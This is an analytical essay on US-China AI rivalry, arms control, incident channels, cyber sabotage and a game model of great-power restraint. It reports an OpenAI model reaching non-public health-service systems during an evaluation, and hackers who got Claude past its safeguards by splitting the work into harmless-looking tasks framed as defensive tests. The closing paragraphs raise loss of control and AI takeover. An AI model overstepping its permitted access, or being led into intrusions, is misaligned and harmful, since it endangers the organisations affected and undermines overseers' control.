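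Aarne and Petrie also consider a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. They see it as similar to deterrence by sabotage but less explosive. Each bloc would be tempted to use this off switch at the start of a war. But if each could still switch off the other's chips after losing its own, it would have something like a second-strike capability, and going first would gain little. The arrangement would be less stable if one country depended on AI far more than the other, or if either kept a secret stock of chips without the switch.

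The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to this. It would take years to design and install, and Aarne and Petrie describe both kinds of guarantee as radical and speculative.

### After New START

Governments are considering limits on AI at a time when nuclear arms control has been weakening. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal.

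This is bad for arms-race stability, since each country now has to plan for whatever the others might build. Its effect on fears about AI is less obvious, because larger arsenals are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, even with AI to find the targets. Russia might therefore feel somewhat safer from an American AI lead without the treaty than with it, though the arms race would be more expensive.

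Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the old treaties to three large nuclear powers and thinks agreements about AI in nuclear forces may be a more promising place to start. It argues that an agreement made now would stay relevant for a while because armed forces take years to absorb new technology, though many people object that AI changes too quickly for diplomats. Commercial companies have also published some of their testing methods, which negotiators could refer to without asking anyone to reveal a secret programme.

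The best-known step toward agreed limits so far is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, in which they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This addresses the fear that a rival will build a machine that retaliates by itself. But neither side can verify the other's compliance, and the statement doesn't cover AI that detects attacks or recommends responses, so a president could launch missiles because of an AI system's false alarm without breaking the agreement.

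### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The first talks took place in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists plans for the two countries to set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that there was no formal agreement on AI itself.

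Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement is potentially much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" military actions. A defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed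 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

If both sides honoured the stricter version, it would slow the automatic exchanges that could turn a small clash into a large one. The looser version would change little, because a general who approves a hundred targets an hour would still count as involved. Humans already approve American strikes, including the one that hit the school in Minab.

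### Could an incident line calm a crisis?

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they don't change the balance of AI power and have no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures are meant to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Examples include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for warships and aircraft that had been harassing each other.

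An accident with AI could easily look like an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A quick warning through an official channel could help ease that suspicion.

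But an attacker could call its attack an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the United States would apologise in either case, an apology gives them no reason to change that estimate. If it would always hand over detailed technical logs after an accident, but could produce convincing ones only 20 per cent of the time after an attack, receiving convincing logs should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 83 per cent. The channel is therefore much more useful if the two sides have already agreed what evidence to exchange.

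The governments don't seem to have done so. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could hinder even those. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That possibility gives Chinese officials good reason to be careful about what they say.

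A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI dialogue for the same reason during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments would most need to know whether a strange failure in their networks was an accident.

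## Could the rivalry become permanent conflict?

If the great powers never agree to limit AI, they could stay hostile for decades. Permanent conflict is a much stronger prediction. Open war between nuclear powers is very unlikely to last that long, but hacking and sabotage could go on much longer because they cost little and rarely provoke a war. AI is already making some of this work cheaper.

### How long rivalries last

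The political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz study rivalries through disputes in which one state threatens or uses military force against another. They usually define a rivalry as enduring if the same two states have at least six such disputes over at least twenty years. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, they identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816. Only 63, about 5 per cent, were enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. According to Goertz and Diehl (1995), in *Taking “enduring” out of enduring rivalry*, enduring rivals are the most conflict-prone pairs of states, but rivalries can also be short.

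The number of enduring rivalries depends on the definition. An update that runs to 2001 lists 115. Some researchers define rivalry by whether leaders regard each other as threatening competitors, regardless of how many disputes they have had.

D. Scott Bennett, in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), found that rivalries become more likely to end the longer they go on. A rivalry has a good chance of never ending only if its yearly chance of ending keeps falling, which is the opposite of what Bennett found. If that yearly chance started at 3 per cent and halved every ten years, nearly two thirds of rivalries would go on for ever. If it stayed at 3 per cent, about 22 per cent would last 50 years and 5 per cent would last a century.

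A study of two centuries cannot prove that every rivalry ends, and some of the rivalries in these lists are still going. Rivalries that end can also resume. The United States and China fought in Korea, nearly fought again over islands near Taiwan in the 1950s, and reconciled in the 1970s because both feared the Soviet Union. Their present rivalry started after that fear had gone.

Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. His results for security threats and political shocks depended on how he measured them. Egypt and Israel had an issue they could settle. They fought four wars between 1948 and 1973, and made peace in 1979 after Israel agreed to return the Sinai peninsula. A lead in AI is harder to hand back than territory, but the American-Soviet rivalry was also largely about relative power, and it ended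 after a new Soviet leader changed his government's goals.

AI might therefore prolong a rivalry most by protecting the governments that conduct it. If AI-run surveillance and propaganda made a regime almost impossible to remove, a change of government would be much less likely to end the rivalry. Rulers still grow old, though, and in *The Future of American Strategy* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations collection, Reid recommends patience with China and Russia partly because both have "presidents for life" in their seventies.

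In the same collection, Thomas Graham calls American rivalry with Russia permanent because of Russia's size, location, resources, nuclear arsenal and history of recovering from defeat, though he notes that Russia was not among the top ten countries for AI investment in 2025. A permanent rivalry need not be a permanent conflict, however. Graham thinks the two countries can live with their rivalry through "competitive coexistence", which would include new talks on strategic stability and some accommodation of Russian interests in the Arctic and Northeast Asia.

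### Safe from nuclear war, free to fight

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability-instability paradox, in which two countries that can destroy each other may feel freer to launch minor attacks, because neither can credibly threaten nuclear war in response. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers seized mountain positions on the Indian side of Kashmir. India drove them out but did not send its army across the line that divides the territory.

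A nuclear arsenal can also protect a country that helps others fight. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Pakistan's nuclear weapons discouraged the United States from doing enough inside Pakistan to eliminate the Taliban's refuge there. The Taliban could keep fighting in Afghanistan, whatever their losses, until the Americans gave up. The protection was only partial, since American forces carried out many drone strikes in Pakistan.

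The statistical evidence is disputed. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that pairs of nuclear states were far less likely than other pairs to fight wars but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 with different methods and found no significant effect on either. There have been so few pairs of nuclear states that a handful of cases can decide the result.

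The paradox is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will let one country disarm another. If both nuclear arsenals stay safe, governments may feel free to hack and sabotage each other indefinitely. If AI makes one arsenal vulnerable, a small attack could look like the start of a disarming strike, so both governments have good reason to avoid small attacks. AI might cause endless low-level conflict or a serious danger of nuclear war, but the two would be hard to sustain together.

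Some attacks already blur the line between the two. In 2025, according to another Hoover Institution essay, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used cheap drones to destroy several Russian strategic bombers. Those bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, probably in part because its missiles and submarines were unharmed. A similar attack on a country with a smaller arsenal could be much more dangerous.

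### Hacking and sabotage without end

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made only a few decisions in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

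This is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it makes each attack more effective. But saving labour can still help attackers succeed by letting them try more targets. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, a team that attacks three organisations has a 27 per cent chance of getting into at least one. If AI lets the same team attack 30, the chance rises to 96 per cent.

Governments didn't need AI to keep such campaigns going for years. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had stayed inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt the infrastructure in a war. In August 2025 the FBI said a separate Chinese campaign against telephone companies had reached some 80 countries. China makes similar accusations. That October it said the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official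 time.

Sabotage can be more violent and still fall short of war. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies towards Ukraine. Poland blamed Russian intelligence and closed a Russian consulate. The next month, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged equipment but failed to cut off the electricity or the heat. Polish officials blamed Russia for this attack too, but neither incident led to war.

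The editors of the French journal *Politique étrangère* ask in Ifri's *On (New) War* (2026) whether an obsession with conflict, combined with technical efficiency, is imposing "a state of permanent latent war". The phrase describes the Polish case quite well. SOFREP's *Is This World War III?*, a commentary on a military news site, goes further and says that peace and conflict are no longer clearly separate. But if peace and conflict look the same, nobody could tell whether the conflict had ended, so calling it permanent predicts very little.

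Restraint is possible even here, at least for a while. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its promise.

Cheap weapons could also prolong great powers' proxy wars. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how rebels in Myanmar, with far fewer resources than the army, built a drone force from 3D-printed frames, old Chinese agricultural drones and salvaged parts. A rebel group that can do this needs less from a foreign sponsor, so the sponsor can afford to support it for longer, but may also find it harder to make the group stop fighting. Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* predicts that terrorists, drug cartels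 and gangs will use the same weapons.

Proxy wars and subversion do a lot of harm without necessarily settling who is stronger. CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* says they matter more than they used to, but did not change the basic balance of power in past wars. That is a reason to take them seriously in a forecast of permanent conflict, because a method that could win would eventually end the contest.

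### Wars that nobody wins

Some writers expect open wars to last longer too. *Войны будущего заменят старые риски новыми, оставив неизменным потенциал катастрофы* (2026), an essay in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, argues that cheap, accurate, mass-produced drones and missiles let small states force bigger and more advanced armies into a stalemate. It predicts that this will continue for the next decade, with indecisive wars that cost a great deal and achieve little. The Economist's *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* (2026) sums up the change as "easier to start, harder to win".

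Ukraine is the usual example. The belt of land where drones and artillery make movement deadly was once 5 kilometres deep and is now often closer to 30, according to *WARS ARE HARD TO WIN* (2026). The evidence from the war with Iran is more varied. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The Iranian government was still in power when the fighting stopped on 8 April.

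Max Boot, writing in the CFR collection, says a common Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor $3.4 million, so Iran could build 97 drones for the price of one Patriot. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, argues that sustained cheap attacks can run down a defender's stocks and leave it less time to make decisions, which may make it more willing to escalate. If so, a stalemate could be less stable than it looks.

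But the advantage can quickly switch sides. Boot reports that Ukraine makes interceptor drones for as little as $1,000 and shoots down more than 90 per cent of the Shaheds that Russia fires. At that price, 35 interceptors cost about as much as one Shahed. Iran succeeded partly because the United States and its partners lacked such interceptors when the war began, a failure of preparation that they can fix.

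A stalemate with heavy losses often gives both sides a reason to stop fighting. In Korea, the front line barely moved for the last two years of the war, and the two sides signed an armistice in 1953. The war lasted three years, but the rivalry has continued for more than 70, with occasional deadly clashes and no peace treaty.

Israel's policy towards Iran comes closer to recurring war. Ray Takeyh, also in the CFR collection, says Israeli officials speak of "mowing the grass", meaning occasional strikes to delay Iran's nuclear and military programmes without expecting to end them. That policy depends on Iran having no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China could strike the other this way without risking its own cities.

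Ifri's *War and Technology* points out that today's debates about future war almost ignore nuclear weapons. That is a serious omission in the case for stalemate, because a nuclear power slowly losing a conventional war could threaten to escalate. The threat might lead to a ceasefire or a catastrophe, and either would end the stalemate.

*How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) cites Global Peace Index figures showing 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since the Second World War, and more than 181,000 people killed in conflicts in 2025. According to the index, AI is likely to make killing cheaper. However, the number of conflicts is weak evidence about the great powers, since most are civil or regional wars and the United States, China and Russia are not openly fighting each other in any of them.

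### When restraint survives

A repeated game can show how likely a surprise bid for dominance must be to succeed before great powers abandon restraint. Each year, two powers choose between restraint and a surprise bid. Each power gets 3 points a year under mutual restraint and 1 point a year in open conflict, while a power that makes a surprise bid gets 5 points in the year of the bid. Each power values a point next year at 0.9 of a point this year, a point the year after at 0.81, and so on.

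Restraint for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Suppose a bid succeeds with probability *s* and then pays 5 a year for ever, which is worth 50. If it fails, the bidder gets 5 in the first year and then conflict for ever, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Restraint is at least as good as a bid if

30 ≥ 50*s* + 14(1 − *s*)

This holds as long as *s* is no more than 16/36, or about 44 per cent. The limit moves a lot if the numbers change.

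| Change to the example | Highest *s* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 44% |
| Conflict costs 10 a year instead of paying 1 | 85% |
| Success pays 10 a year after the first year | 20% |
| Each power values next year at 0.6 of this year | 17% |
| Every year of restraint has a 5% chance of ending by mistake in conflict for ever | 27% |
| Conflict after a failed bid lasts five years, then restraint returns | 21% |

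Secure nuclear forces discourage a bid by making success less likely and failure much worse. Superintelligence might do the opposite. If success were worth 1,000 a year after the first, a power would make a bid even with a 0.2 per cent chance of success. But if failure also meant losing 1,000 a year, the minimum chance would rise to about 50 per cent. An enormous prize therefore ends restraint only if losing isn't comparably terrible, or if a bid is more likely to succeed than to fail.

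Restraint also fails if the powers care too little about the future. If they value next year only half as much as this year, the limit falls to zero. A government that expects AI to decide everything within a few years may value the future that little, even if that expectation is wrong.

What each side believes matters as much as the true odds. Suppose American leaders put their chance of success at 30 per cent, too low to justify a bid, while Chinese leaders think the American chance is 60 per cent. China would expect an American bid and might make its own first.

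The game assumes that a failed bid leads to permanent conflict, so it can't show that this would happen. At any point in the conflict, both powers would have good reason to try to return to restraint, which is worth 30 to each of them, compared with 10 for fighting on. But if they expect to make peace after five years, they lose less from a failed bid, so the limit drops from 44 to 21 per cent and making a bid becomes more tempting.

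Hacking needs a different version of the model, because no state would start a permanent war over stolen data. Suppose a power that hacks a restrained rival gets a payoff of 3.5 that year instead of 3. If the rival catches it, they hack each other permanently, and each gets 2.9 a year. Restraint then requires at least a 56 per cent chance of catching the hacker each year. If mutual hacking is more harmful and gives each power only 2.5 a year, an 11 per cent chance is enough.

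Low-level conflict may persist partly because it does so little damage that neither side gains much by stopping it. AI could help end such conflict by making attacks more destructive, which would give both sides more reason to reach an agreement. It could also prolong the conflict by making attacks harder to trace, which would make an agreement harder to keep.

### How the contest could end

One side might win without disarming its nuclear rival by force, as the United States did against the Soviet Union in the Cold War. If AI made one country many times richer, its rival's allies might drift away, and its rival's citizens might eventually lose faith in their own system. The loser would still have nuclear weapons and could resist any demand that threatened its survival. Such a victory may not last, since Russia kept its arsenal after 1991 and was a serious rival again within about twenty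 years.

The rivals might settle instead. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but in 1950 the French government proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under a joint authority. Germany had recently suffered a total defeat, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. That fear also brought the United States and China together in the 1970s, but they have no such common enemy now. A frightening accident with AI, or a third party that used AI to threaten them both, might bring them together again, though either could as easily make them more suspicious of each other.

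They might also run out of money, weapons or willing soldiers. Russia has had more than 1.2 million casualties in Ukraine, according to Graham, and its economy grew by less than 1 per cent in 2025. Boot cites warnings that the United States could use up its key munitions within a week in a war with China, and replacing them would take years. If AI and robots could run the factories and do most of the fighting, the great powers would take longer to exhaust themselves.

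Unmanned systems would probably not entirely remove exhaustion as a limit on war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in these systems and too little in the large numbers of people a major war would still require. Robots also need metals, chips and electricity, which an enemy can attack. But exhaustion is unlikely to end low-level conflict, because a few hundred hackers and their computers cost a large country almost nothing.

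Finally, people might lose control of the AI, which Rendall and colleagues list among the risks of the race. A superintelligence that took power from both governments would end their rivalry, but in a way that neither would have accepted. Less capable systems might instead prolong a conflict after both governments wanted to stop. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still infecting hundreds of thousands of computers more than ten years later, long after its makers had stopped directing it. Conficker could only follow its original instructions, but a program that could find new software flaws and choose new targets might keep attacking a country with which its makers had already made peace.
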